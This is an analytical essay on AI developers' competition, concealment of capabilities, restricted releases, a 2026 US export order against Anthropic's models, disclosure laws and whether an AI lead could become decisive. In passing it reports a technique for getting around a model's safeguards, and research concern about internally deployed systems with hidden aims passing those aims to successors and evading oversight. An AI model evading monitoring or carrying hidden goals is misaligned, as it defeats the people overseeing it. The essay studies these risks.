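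OpenAI withdrew that update within days, after public ridicule. Concern for its reputation clearly affected the company, but only after the release. Similar concern had held Google back for longer, until ChatGPT made waiting look more embarrassing than releasing early. When a Bard advertisement contained an error about a space telescope, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still opened Bard to the public six weeks later.

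The threat of regulation has had a measurable effect in China. Ding and Anderson link the proposed export ban to decisions by Tencent and Moonshot to weaken their models' ability to attack computer systems. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Metro Libre reports that the released model solved 81 per cent of the problems on a cyber test, compared with 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted version.

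Anthropic's founders have argued for a "race to the top", in which a developer at the frontier adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them to attract customers, staff and public approval. Some evidence supports this. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy on which safeguards it would require as its models became more capable. OpenAI published a similar policy three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies, including Zhipu, promised at a summit in Seoul to write their own. Governments were also pressing for such policies, so Anthropic's example can't be the only reason they spread.

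Companies have copied each other's safety policies more readily than each other's delays. A policy costs little and everyone can see it, while an extra month of testing loses sales and outsiders may never hear of it. Some policies also let a company loosen its safeguards if a rival does, so weaker safeguards can spread too. Companies took more expensive precautions in 2026, such as Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview only to selected organisations and the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, but these followed dangerous capabilities or actual incidents and were influenced little by rivals' caution.

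The thesis also requires the careful developer to compete at the frontier, since few would copy a company that had fallen behind. Competing there shortens other developers' leads, as when an Anthropic model ended GPT-4's year as the leading model.

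## Why competitors conceal what they have

Rivals learn from every release. They can test the model, distil it, or see that a goal they had doubted is within reach. A developer can limit what rivals learn by concealing part of what it has, and sometimes its government orders it to.

### Four kinds of concealment

A developer can hide that a capability exists. It can announce the capability but hide how it works, as American companies do when they withhold their models' weights and full reasoning. It can announce a model but let only selected people use it. Or it can keep a model for its own staff and research, which is called internal deployment.

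Hiding how a model works mainly protects the developer's lead by slowing copying. It protects the public only if the method would be dangerous if others had it, such as an easy way to remove a model's safeguards.

Limiting access to a model can protect both the public and the company's lead, because it keeps criminals from misusing the model and rivals from training their own models on its outputs. Who gets access is better evidence of the company's motive than the limit itself. A company has reason to admit security experts who work for its competitors if it is worried about hackers, and to exclude them if it is worried about the competitors.

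Hiding a capability's existence protects a competitor's lead from imitators and regulators. It seldom protects the public, since people can't prepare for a danger they haven't heard of. A short delay can be an exception. For example, security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and the public some weeks later, when a fix is ready.

Internal deployment keeps a model away from outside criminals, but the company can still make mistakes with it. It can protect a lead better than the other methods, because the company can use the model to build the next one while rivals have nothing to copy.

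A company may restrict one product for several of these reasons. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected organisations. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 does not respond to prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation, and gives degraded answers about building cutting-edge AI. The blocks on security, biology and chemistry protect the public, and the block on distillation protects Anthropic's lead. The degraded answers may do some of both, since they hamper rivals and also slow the AI-driven AI research that Amodei fears, though only outside Anthropic.

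### What military planners reveal

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses military capabilities that, unlike a new tank, may stop working once an enemy learns of them. In the 1960s, the United States could track Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret because it feared the Soviets would make them harder to find. A spy ring eventually revealed the secret, and the Americans took years to recover some of the tracking ability they had lost.

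Secrecy has a political drawback, because a weapon can't deter enemies who don't know it exists. A government can announce the weapon without showing it, but its enemies may not believe the claim. If the government demonstrates the weapon to prove the claim, they may learn enough to counter it.

Earlier scholars mostly concluded that states have little reason to reveal secret military capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states have more reason to do so in a long peacetime competition. They expect a state to reveal a capability if the state has or could develop another way to do the same job, and if the adversary seems unlikely to respond effectively. Their case study of Cold War submarine hunting supports both predictions.

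Their earlier essay gives an example of each choice. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Americans kept it secret because it would have been hard to replace and fairly easy to counter. But after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications. The United States had other ways of listening, changing procedures would have been expensive for the Soviets, and the intercepts showed that Moscow was lying.

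States can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were real and apparently fed them false technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this middle course and warns that a weapon kept completely secret may fail when needed because nobody has practised with it under realistic conditions. An AI model that no outsider has tested has a similar weakness.

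A competitor can look stronger or weaker than it is. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak observing that Soviet warships looked invincible because their designers crowded the decks with missiles and antennae, while better American ships looked plain because their missiles were inside the hull. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that a state can exploit such misjudgements by revealing just enough to make rivals spend money on defences against something they only partly understand. Japan unintentionally prompted its rivals to spend money in the 1980s by announcing its Fifth Generation project.

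AI companies mostly act as Green and Long would expect. A developer that plans to have a better model in two months loses little by showing its present one. It hides the training methods behind all its models because they are harder to replace and competitors would adopt them quickly. Competitors usually copy a new AI capability, whereas the usual response to a new weapon is to defend against it. Copying is a risk with weapons too, and Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate in *Correspondence* how far secret military technology might spread.

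### What openness does to an AI race

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers openness about code, capabilities, safety methods and goals separately because they have different effects. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More developers can then get close to the leader, which gives the leader less time to pause for safety work.

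Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare, but it also shows a government that wants to take over a project when and where to step in. A company that wants to stay independent therefore has a reason to hide how good its systems are. Bostrom also notes that a developer might profit from a secret without selling it, for instance by trading shares before others learn what the technology can do. In the formal models, information about a close rival can also make a race more dangerous.

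Bostrom thinks openness about safety methods is clearly good, as long as it does not reveal too much else. Developers get frequent feedback on what their systems can do and much less on whether those systems are safe, so they can fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, and outsiders can correct them.

A developer that followed this analysis would publish its safety methods and what its systems can do, but keep its training methods secret. A developer that cared only about winning would also keep its training methods secret, so doing so reveals little about a company's motives. Hiding dangerous capabilities is more suspicious, because a developer that followed the analysis would disclose them.

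### When a secret is worth more than a sale

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer gains 10 by releasing a model, but the release shortens its lead by three months because rivals learn from the model. If each month of lead is worth 2, the developer loses 6 and does better to release it. If each month is worth 5, the developer loses 15 and does better to keep the model secret. The break-even value is about 3.3 per month.

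The developer might also give access only to a few trusted customers. Suppose that this earns 4 and costs half a month. The developer's gain or loss, compared with secrecy, is then:

| Value of a month of lead | Full release | Limited access | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | −5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 10 | −20 | −1 | 0 |

Full release is best when a month is worth less than 2.4, limited access is best from 2.4 to 8, and secrecy is best above 8. Companies did begin to limit access to their strongest models in 2026, but they might have done so only because they feared misuse.

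A more capable model also earns more, so concealment becomes more attractive only if the value of the lead grows faster than the income from release. This could well happen as AI approaches a capability that would let its owner dominate rivals, because customers can pay only so much for a product, while a month's head start might by then decide who holds power. The developer would also have more reason to fear regulation or a rival's pre-emptive attack.

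The case for secrecy weakens if the secret is likely to get out. Suppose a month of lead is worth 5 and there is an even chance that rivals will learn just as much without a release. The developer then expects to lose 7.5 even if it says nothing. Release adds only another 7.5 to the expected loss and brings a gain of 10, so it is again the better choice. With these numbers, full release beats secrecy whenever the chance of a leak is above one in three.

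A developer that needs revenue to buy its next chips may be unable to keep its models secret. But investors have funded at least one company that planned to wait before releasing anything. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. Less than a year later, investors valued the company at about $32 billion, though it had no product. In November 2025 Sutskever said he might change the plan, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it.

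### Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the best-known case of a company announcing a model while withholding general access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes how the company gave the model to organisations responsible for important software so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. It said the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

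Anthropic hid little about what Claude Mythos Preview could do. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company published a 244-page account of the model's capabilities and tests, the first time it had done so for a model it was not selling.

Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, so their inclusion among the launch partners suggests that Anthropic cared about more than its lead. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Google has also invested billions in Anthropic and early access pleases large customers. All the partners were American, and withholding the model from everyone else also kept Chinese developers from distilling it, whether or not Anthropic intended that.

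Anthropic had earlier considered no existing safeguards sufficient, but within three months it had a public version of a Mythos-level model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic says it had built better safeguards. The commercial appeal of a public version would also have pushed it toward release.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Anthropic extended Glasswing, its restricted programme, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and that vetted security teams and life scientists can now apply for access. The public Fable 5.2 has the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5.2. The public version scored 74.6 per cent on a test of scientific research tasks, and the restricted one scored 75.3. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks on which its safeguards intervene, so the public seems to lose little outside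 the dangerous fields.

The head start helped defenders only if they used it. A model can find a flaw in an afternoon, but some hospitals and power companies take months to install the patch.

### Results from models nobody else can use

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It said it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. In October 2026 it published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that results without such proofs might contain errors.

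OpenAI showed what its model could do but hid how it worked, much as the United States did with stealth. Mathematicians can check the proofs without using the model, and publishing them helps OpenAI attract researchers and impress investors. Rivals can't distil the model, though they can learn from the manuscripts and now know that such results are possible.

A proof produced by an AI model doesn't show how often the model failed, how much computing power it used or how much people helped. Success in mathematics also doesn't show what the model could do in biology or hacking. Outsiders would need access to the model to test that.

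Developers have also kept models to themselves for months while testing them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The delay gives a company time to find problems, but its employees may be using the model for research in the meantime.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Governments can restrict access too. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government sent Anthropic an export control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. The order did not ban American users, but Anthropic shut both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down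 Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also find. Dong-Ilbo's *Who controls access to AI?* (2026), a South Korean newspaper column, says instead that the letter warned of organisations linked to China. Anthropic had the letter, but it also had an interest in making the order look unreasonable.

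A ban on foreigners is an odd response to a faulty safeguard, because an American criminal could exploit the same fault. It makes more sense as a way to protect against foreign governments and keep a national lead. But it may also have been the quickest option, since export control law is mostly about foreigners.

The government began by letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations on 26 June, according to the Free Press Journal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* says they operate and defend critical infrastructure, and that Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including foreign ones. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with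 American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

Anthropic had meanwhile added a new classifier, a program that screens requests. The company said the classifier blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stopped more harmless programming requests. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

Keeping Fable 5 internal would have protected Anthropic from such an order only if officials had not known about the model. The US government had helped test its safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and the order applied to Anthropic's own offices. Developers could still conclude from the order that a public release invites government interference, as Bostrom's analysis suggests. Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

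### How Japan and other allies read the order

Japanese politicians were already worried about dependence. A week before the order, the digital minister, Matsumoto Hisashi, warned that Japan could become an "AI colony" if it fell behind (Stanciuc, 2026, *Japan risks becoming an ‘AI colony’, its digital minister warns*). He was defending a bill to relax consent rules for using data, so the warning had a domestic purpose.

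After the order, Japan's finance minister, Katayama Satsuki, said that the United States should explain itself. ABC Color's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA* (2026) reports that she also accepted that such models carried risks and wanted faster work on those risks. She had written over the weekend that the Japanese government and some financial institutions kept the same rights of use under an agreement with the US Treasury. It is unclear what use those rights were while Anthropic had both models switched off for everyone, though they may have concerned an earlier model that the order did not cover.

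Taira, Japan's former digital minister, said in *Japan Shifts to Proactive Cyberdefense* that the country must spread its risks and stop other countries from seizing control of its choke points. He said Japan has to use Palantir's software because it plans joint military operations with the United States, but should develop an alternative so that it doesn't rely on Palantir alone.

Others reacted in much the same way. The Dong-A Ilbo column reports that the European Commission cited the order as a reason to strengthen Europe's technological independence. The column urges South Korea to build domestic models for defence and government, use systems that can switch between suppliers, and make something other countries can't do without. Its example of such a product is the most advanced chip-printing machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. That position gives the Netherlands a say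 in export controls.

Whatever its purpose, the order left allies that depended on Fable 5 without access for almost three weeks. That gave Washington's allies a reason to buy or build alternatives, including Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can switch off from abroad. If many do, the order will have protected a lead in capability at some cost to American exports.

### AI research out of public view

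*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines what might happen if companies stop releasing their best systems. If AI becomes good enough at AI research, a company may gain more by using it to build a better system than by selling it. The company could then go through several rounds of recursive self-improvement without releasing a new product to the public.

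Such a speed-up means that the same delay hides more progress. Suppose a company's public models are four months behind its internal ones. If AI triples the speed of research inside the company, those four months hide as much progress as a year does today. A government that judged the situation by public products would then base its plans on outdated information.

Apollo Research is concerned that an AI system with hidden aims could work on its successors and pass those aims on, without anyone outside the company having a chance to notice. It is also concerned that a system that did exactly what the company wanted could give it enormous power before the public or the government understood what the company had.

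METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticises safety policies that focus on testing models before public release. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. An AI model can do harm before it has any customers, for instance if someone steals it or an employee misuses it. METR therefore wants companies to test models earlier, during development, and to tell outsiders more about what they are building.

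METR has since studied what new models could do without being caught inside the companies that build them. According to Robert Wiblin, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta cooperated in the study before the public knew that some of the models existed.

Nobody knows how much AI will speed up AI research. Experiments need computing power as well as ideas, so a thousand AI researchers may spend much of their time waiting for chips. A company that keeps its models private also misses out on reports of failures from millions of users. These limits might keep a secret lead small, but if they don't, the company could find out long before outsiders do.

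A rule that applies only to released models can encourage concealment. If a company needs a safety test to sell a model but not to use it for research, it has another reason to keep the model internal. Governments regulate other dangerous technologies even when they are not for sale. American laboratories that hold anthrax or similar agents, for example, must register with the government.

### What the law makes developers disclose

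California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they make it available to others.

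The Californian law also covers internal use. The plan must explain how the company handles catastrophic risks from models it uses itself, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers.

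The public doesn't see the summaries, and the state largely relies on companies to assess themselves. A company may also remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes. The highest fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company under the strictest rules. A well-funded company with no products, like Safe Superintelligence, has too little revenue to fall under those rules, so it wouldn't have to send the summaries even if it had the most capable model in the world.

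New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law, but gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee those developers.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. It must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

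Most of these European duties apply only if the company puts the model on the European market. The Act's preamble exempts a model that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether this exemption covers research on the next commercial model. The Act does not cover systems that serve only military or national security purposes.

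None of these laws requires companies to publish their training methods or keep the public informed about their best internal models. A 2023 order by President Joe Biden came closer by requiring companies to tell the government about very large training runs and their safety tests, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Whether anyone would notice a secret project

Large data centres are hard to hide. One with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs about 150 megawatts of power, as much as more than 100,000 American homes use. Satellites can photograph its power lines and cooling equipment, and analysts can combine the pictures with building permits and records of chip sales to estimate its computing power. A project that needed a new data centre of this size would probably attract notice within months.

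Aerial photographs of a data center don't show what its chips are doing. A company with a gigawatt of computing power could put a tenth of it into a secret project, and the site would look the same. Better algorithms are even harder to detect, because they get more from chips that everyone already knows about.

American spy satellites photographed the Soviet Moon rocket on its launch pad in the 1960s, when Moscow still kept the programme secret. But the Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for well over a decade. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat, whose laboratories could pass for medical ones. Western governments had suspicions but learned the programme's size only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. An AI project in a commercial data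 centre could be hidden in a similar way, because the same chips can serve customers or train a secret model.

Competitors are therefore likely to learn more from people than from buildings. Employees change jobs, talk to friends and sometimes go to the press. Intelligence services can recruit them or break into their computers. In November 2023 Reuters reported on a secret OpenAI project called Q*. The project led to o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released ten months after the report. Also in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion system and took details of its technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, and the New York Times revealed the theft more than a year later.

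Silence can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing research on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. A similar silence would be harder to notice in AI today, because the leading American companies already publish few of their best methods.

Automation could also make secrets easier to keep. A laboratory that needs a thousand researchers has a thousand people who might talk. If AI systems did most of the work, a few dozen people might be enough, and an intelligence service would have far fewer potential recruits. A foreign government would probably still know where the data centre was and roughly how many chips it held, but not whether the model inside was two months or a year ahead of the public ones.

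## When a lead would become decisive

A seven-month lead can earn its holder a great deal of money without giving it power over anybody. Much of the talk of a race rests on the fear that a lead could one day give its holder the power to rule. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage, technological or otherwise, large enough for its holder to dominate the world.

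The definition concerns what the holder could do, so a state might have such an advantage and never use it. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on what rivals have. As EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes, a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and dominating the world may take far more power than destroying it. Russia and the United States, for example, could destroy each other, but neither can give the other orders.

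Being first does not by itself bring decisive power. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first human being into orbit, and gained mostly prestige. Even a monopoly can fall short, as when Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948 although the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. Ordinary military superiority lets a state win most of the wars it might fight, but there are still some rivals it dares not attack. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea and a vastly larger economy, but it has not been able to make the Kim family give up its weapons. The political scientist James Fearon uses the North Korean example in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

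### AI that speeds up AI research

Suppose two developers are seven months apart, and AI makes research 12 times as fast once a developer reaches a certain capability. In the seven months before the follower reaches that point, the leader makes seven years of progress at the normal pace. If the follower then speeds up equally, it is still only seven months behind, but the gap between their systems is about as large as the gap between today's systems and those of late 2019, when OpenAI's GPT-2 could barely keep a story going for a page.

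The leader might therefore have a decisive advantage for a few months and then lose it. To keep it, the leader would have to use its better AI to control its rivals or stop their research before they caught up.

The main doubt is whether research would speed up twelvefold, because automated researchers may have to wait for chips. If research became only three times as fast, the same lead would grow to 21 months of normal progress. That is not much more than the 14 months by which the best Chinese models trailed in May 2024, when no company or state dominated the others.

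Followers might also copy the leader's methods. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects this to become much harder once AI systems do the research, because no human employees will know the important secrets and no human spies can join the team. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. That condition may not hold, because other countries would have a strong reason to do either if they were about to be overtaken.

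### Cyber attacks and new weapons

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked US senators to imagine a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his warning that such a system might enable a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the victim unable to strike back by the same means.

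For such an attack to be decisive, the victim must also be unable to strike back with missiles, and the damage must last. Fearon doubts that either condition would hold. A state can separate its nuclear command systems from outside networks. If an attacker disables them anyway, the state will eventually repair them unless the attacker has meanwhile destroyed its weapons or overthrown its government. Stuxnet, the best-known cyber weapon, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview.

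Fearon concedes that a state might gain a great deal, at least for a while, if it could clear every intruder out of its own military systems while disabling the enemy's. He doesn't know whether that is possible. If both sides have similar abilities, neither can be sure its equipment will work, and both may hesitate to start a war.

AI could also design new weapons or find hidden enemy forces in satellite pictures and intercepted messages. The hard step is turning a good design into thousands of working weapons and an army that can use them, which takes factories, tests and many small decisions that people disagree about. Azerbaijan adopted drones early, and they helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, but this was a disputed region whose defenders had no nuclear weapons. Fearon guesses that AI will help defenders more than attackers in conventional war, because attackers have to cross ground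 where better sensors can detect them. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, also expects AGI to bring military advantages, but thinks people can easily overstate them and the benefit of having them first.

Fearon expects the better propaganda that AI makes possible to divide people and make them more sceptical, as social media already have. Some people expect AI to give its owner control over opinion in rival countries. An AI that could make large majorities believe whatever its owner wanted would be decisive, but Fearon considers this fanciful.

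### Growing faster than everyone else

A country might also dominate the world without attacking anyone, by growing its economy until all others were tiny by comparison. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

A simple calculation shows the basic idea. Suppose a country produces 25 per cent of the world's output, roughly the American share. AI makes its economy grow by 30 per cent a year, while all the others grow by 3 per cent. Davidson (2021), in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, used 30 per cent as the threshold for explosive growth of the world economy. The country starts with a third as much output as all other countries combined, and this ratio is multiplied by 1.30/1.03, or about 1.262, every year. After t years it is

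(1/3) × 1.262^t.

The country has half of world output when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 3 / ln 1.262, or about 4.7 years. It has 90 per cent when the ratio reaches 9, after about 14.2 years. If other countries grow faster than 3 per cent, it takes longer:

| Growth in all other countries | Years until the country has half of world output | Years until it has 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.7 | 14.2 |
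| 10% | 6.6 | 19.7 |
| 20% | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| 30% | never | never |

The others might also start slowly and then catch up. If they reached 30 per cent growth seven months after the leader, which is roughly the present gap between American and Chinese models, the leader's share would stop rising at 28 per cent. After a two-year delay it would stop at 35 per cent. To reach half, the leader would have to keep everyone else's growth at 3 per cent for the full 4.7 years.

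A shortage of factories and energy might also stop the leader. By the time it had 90 per cent of world output, its economy would be 41 times its present size. If American electricity use grew in proportion, the United States would need more than five times as much electricity as the whole world generates today. No large country has ever sustained growth of 30 per cent a year. China's economy grew about 14 per cent in 2007, its best year in recent decades. Davidson estimates that robots and factories could double in number about once a year after AGI, which would be more than fast enough, but he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

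### Where Davidson's argument differs

Davidson doesn't assume that other countries stay at 3 per cent. He supposes that once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can spend its output on making more workers, who produce more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger. His graphs use the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the output at the start and k is a constant. It follows that an economy's growth rate is always k times its output. Take two countries that don't trade, one twice the size of the other, which begin by growing at 6 and 3 per cent a year. After 15 years the larger economy is 11 times the size of the smaller, although both have the same technology. The equation makes the larger economy infinite less than two years later, so it can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth down.

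Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow like one large economy. If a country with 25 per cent of world output tried to grow without trade, the countries producing the other 75 per cent could form a bloc and outgrow it. In Davidson's model, a country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. He thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. He calculates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

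Under the simple calculation, a country could go from 25 to 50 per cent, where Davidson's argument starts to apply, but only if nobody else could copy its growth for almost five years.

No country makes everything it needs, and if trade stopped, the United States would have to learn to do without ASML's chip-printing machines. But if the break cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, each country's share of world output would stay the same. A leader with more than half of world output could withstand the temporary loss and then pull ahead. It might not have to stop trading, because it could threaten to do so to get better terms.

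Davidson finds the objection about copying much stronger. AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. In his example, American AI tells German workers how to build better robots in German factories, and those robots build the next generation there. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales by competing American companies, which would make Americans poorer in the short run.

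Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort. It might happen if a small group seized power in the United States, or if a bloc of American allies extended the current chip controls to shut out authoritarian countries. Members of such a bloc would have some reason to worry about being outgrown themselves, because if 51 of 100 equal economies outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and a single country's government could prevent a breakaway.

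A country that was far ahead could make its lead last by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country with 90 per cent of world output claimed 90 per cent of the sunlight that misses Earth, it would keep its advantage even after other countries caught up with its technology. Davidson doesn't know whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim nearly all of that sunlight.

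A single company would find this harder. The world has about $400 trillion worth of buildings, machines and other productive capital. A company that began with $1 trillion would have to double its capital nine times to have more than everyone else. That would take nine months if its capital doubled every month, but almost nine years if it doubled every year. Davidson has since said that rapid progress in software makes faster doubling more plausible. While its capital grew, the company would also have to keep its monopoly on frontier AI and persuade its government not to step in.

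### Whether nuclear forces would survive

Davidson does not address whether other states would use force to stop a country from outgrowing them. Several have nuclear weapons, and some have a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of their weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker. In an 80,000 Hours interview, two researchers on nuclear deterrence explain that fear of retaliation has made it difficult for states to impose their wishes on nuclear-armed rivals. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) say the same fear helped keep the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war, and ask whether AGI would remove it.

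Fearon thinks a lead would not become decisive. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Fearon compares such wars to wrestling matches, in which size and strength count, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A poor state that cares enough about the outcome can outbid a rich one. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population, but nobody can safely invade it because it has nuclear weapons.

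To escape this, a state would have to destroy practically all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop practically all of them from arriving. Suppose the enemy has 200 weapons, hidden separately, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. On average, two will survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need the chance of missing each weapon to be no more than about one in 20,000. It also could not rehearse the attack under real conditions, so even a superintelligent planner would have trouble estimating the odds.

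This calculation assumes that each weapon survives or fails independently. But a flaw in the enemy's command system might disable all 200 weapons at once, so Fearon wants states to isolate their command systems much more thoroughly.

He also expects defenders to respond cheaply to better sensors. They can build decoys, move launchers at random or put missile submarines in large lakes such as Superior and Baikal, beyond the reach of an enemy's submarine hunters. Even perfect missile defence would not make a country safe, because an enemy could use underwater drones or smuggle small bombs into its cities. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields.

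*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that nuclear weapons will probably only delay the point at which a lead in AI becomes decisive. It reasons that states have to keep making their nuclear forces harder to destroy, and that a state without AI comparable to the leader's will eventually do this too slowly. A missile submarine, for example, takes years to build and serves for about four decades. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast, a decade would bring a century of progress at the old pace, and today's newest submarines would still be in service.

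The two sides disagree mainly about whether hiding weapons will stay easier than finding them. Fearon points out that no amount of intelligence lets a planner predict a coin toss, so a commander can make a submarine's route unpredictable by choosing it at random. But an attacker doesn't need to predict the route if its sensors can track the submarine. Fearon also admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he objects that no defence will ever seem good enough if people may credit AI with any power they can imagine.

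Fearon has the stronger case for any lead that lasts months or a few years, because an attacker would be risking its own cities on a plan it had never tested. His case is weaker if the leader stays far ahead for decades, but the leader would then have to stop everyone from copying its AI for that long.

Nuclear weapons protect a country's territory much better than they protect its share of world output. A country whose economy grew at 30 per cent a year would not have to cross anyone's border, and its rivals would not face a particular day on which they had to choose between giving in and going to war. To stop that growth, they would have to threaten nuclear war over another country's factories, and few people would believe the threat unless the rivals saw the growth as a danger to their own survival. A small nuclear power could stay independent with a tiny share of the world economy, as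 North Korea does. The leader would then not dominate the world completely, but it might decide almost everything outside that country's borders.

### Competition without a finish line

The leader in AI may change many times, as it has since 2024, without anyone winning. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) compares the competition to a contest with several events and argues that national strategy should emphasise resilience and managing risks. A country can be ahead in models and behind in robots, power stations or adoption, and strength in one area may not make up for weakness in another. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* likewise argues that nobody can win an AI arms race between the United States and China, and that the race has already hurt many, including chip companies that have lost sales.

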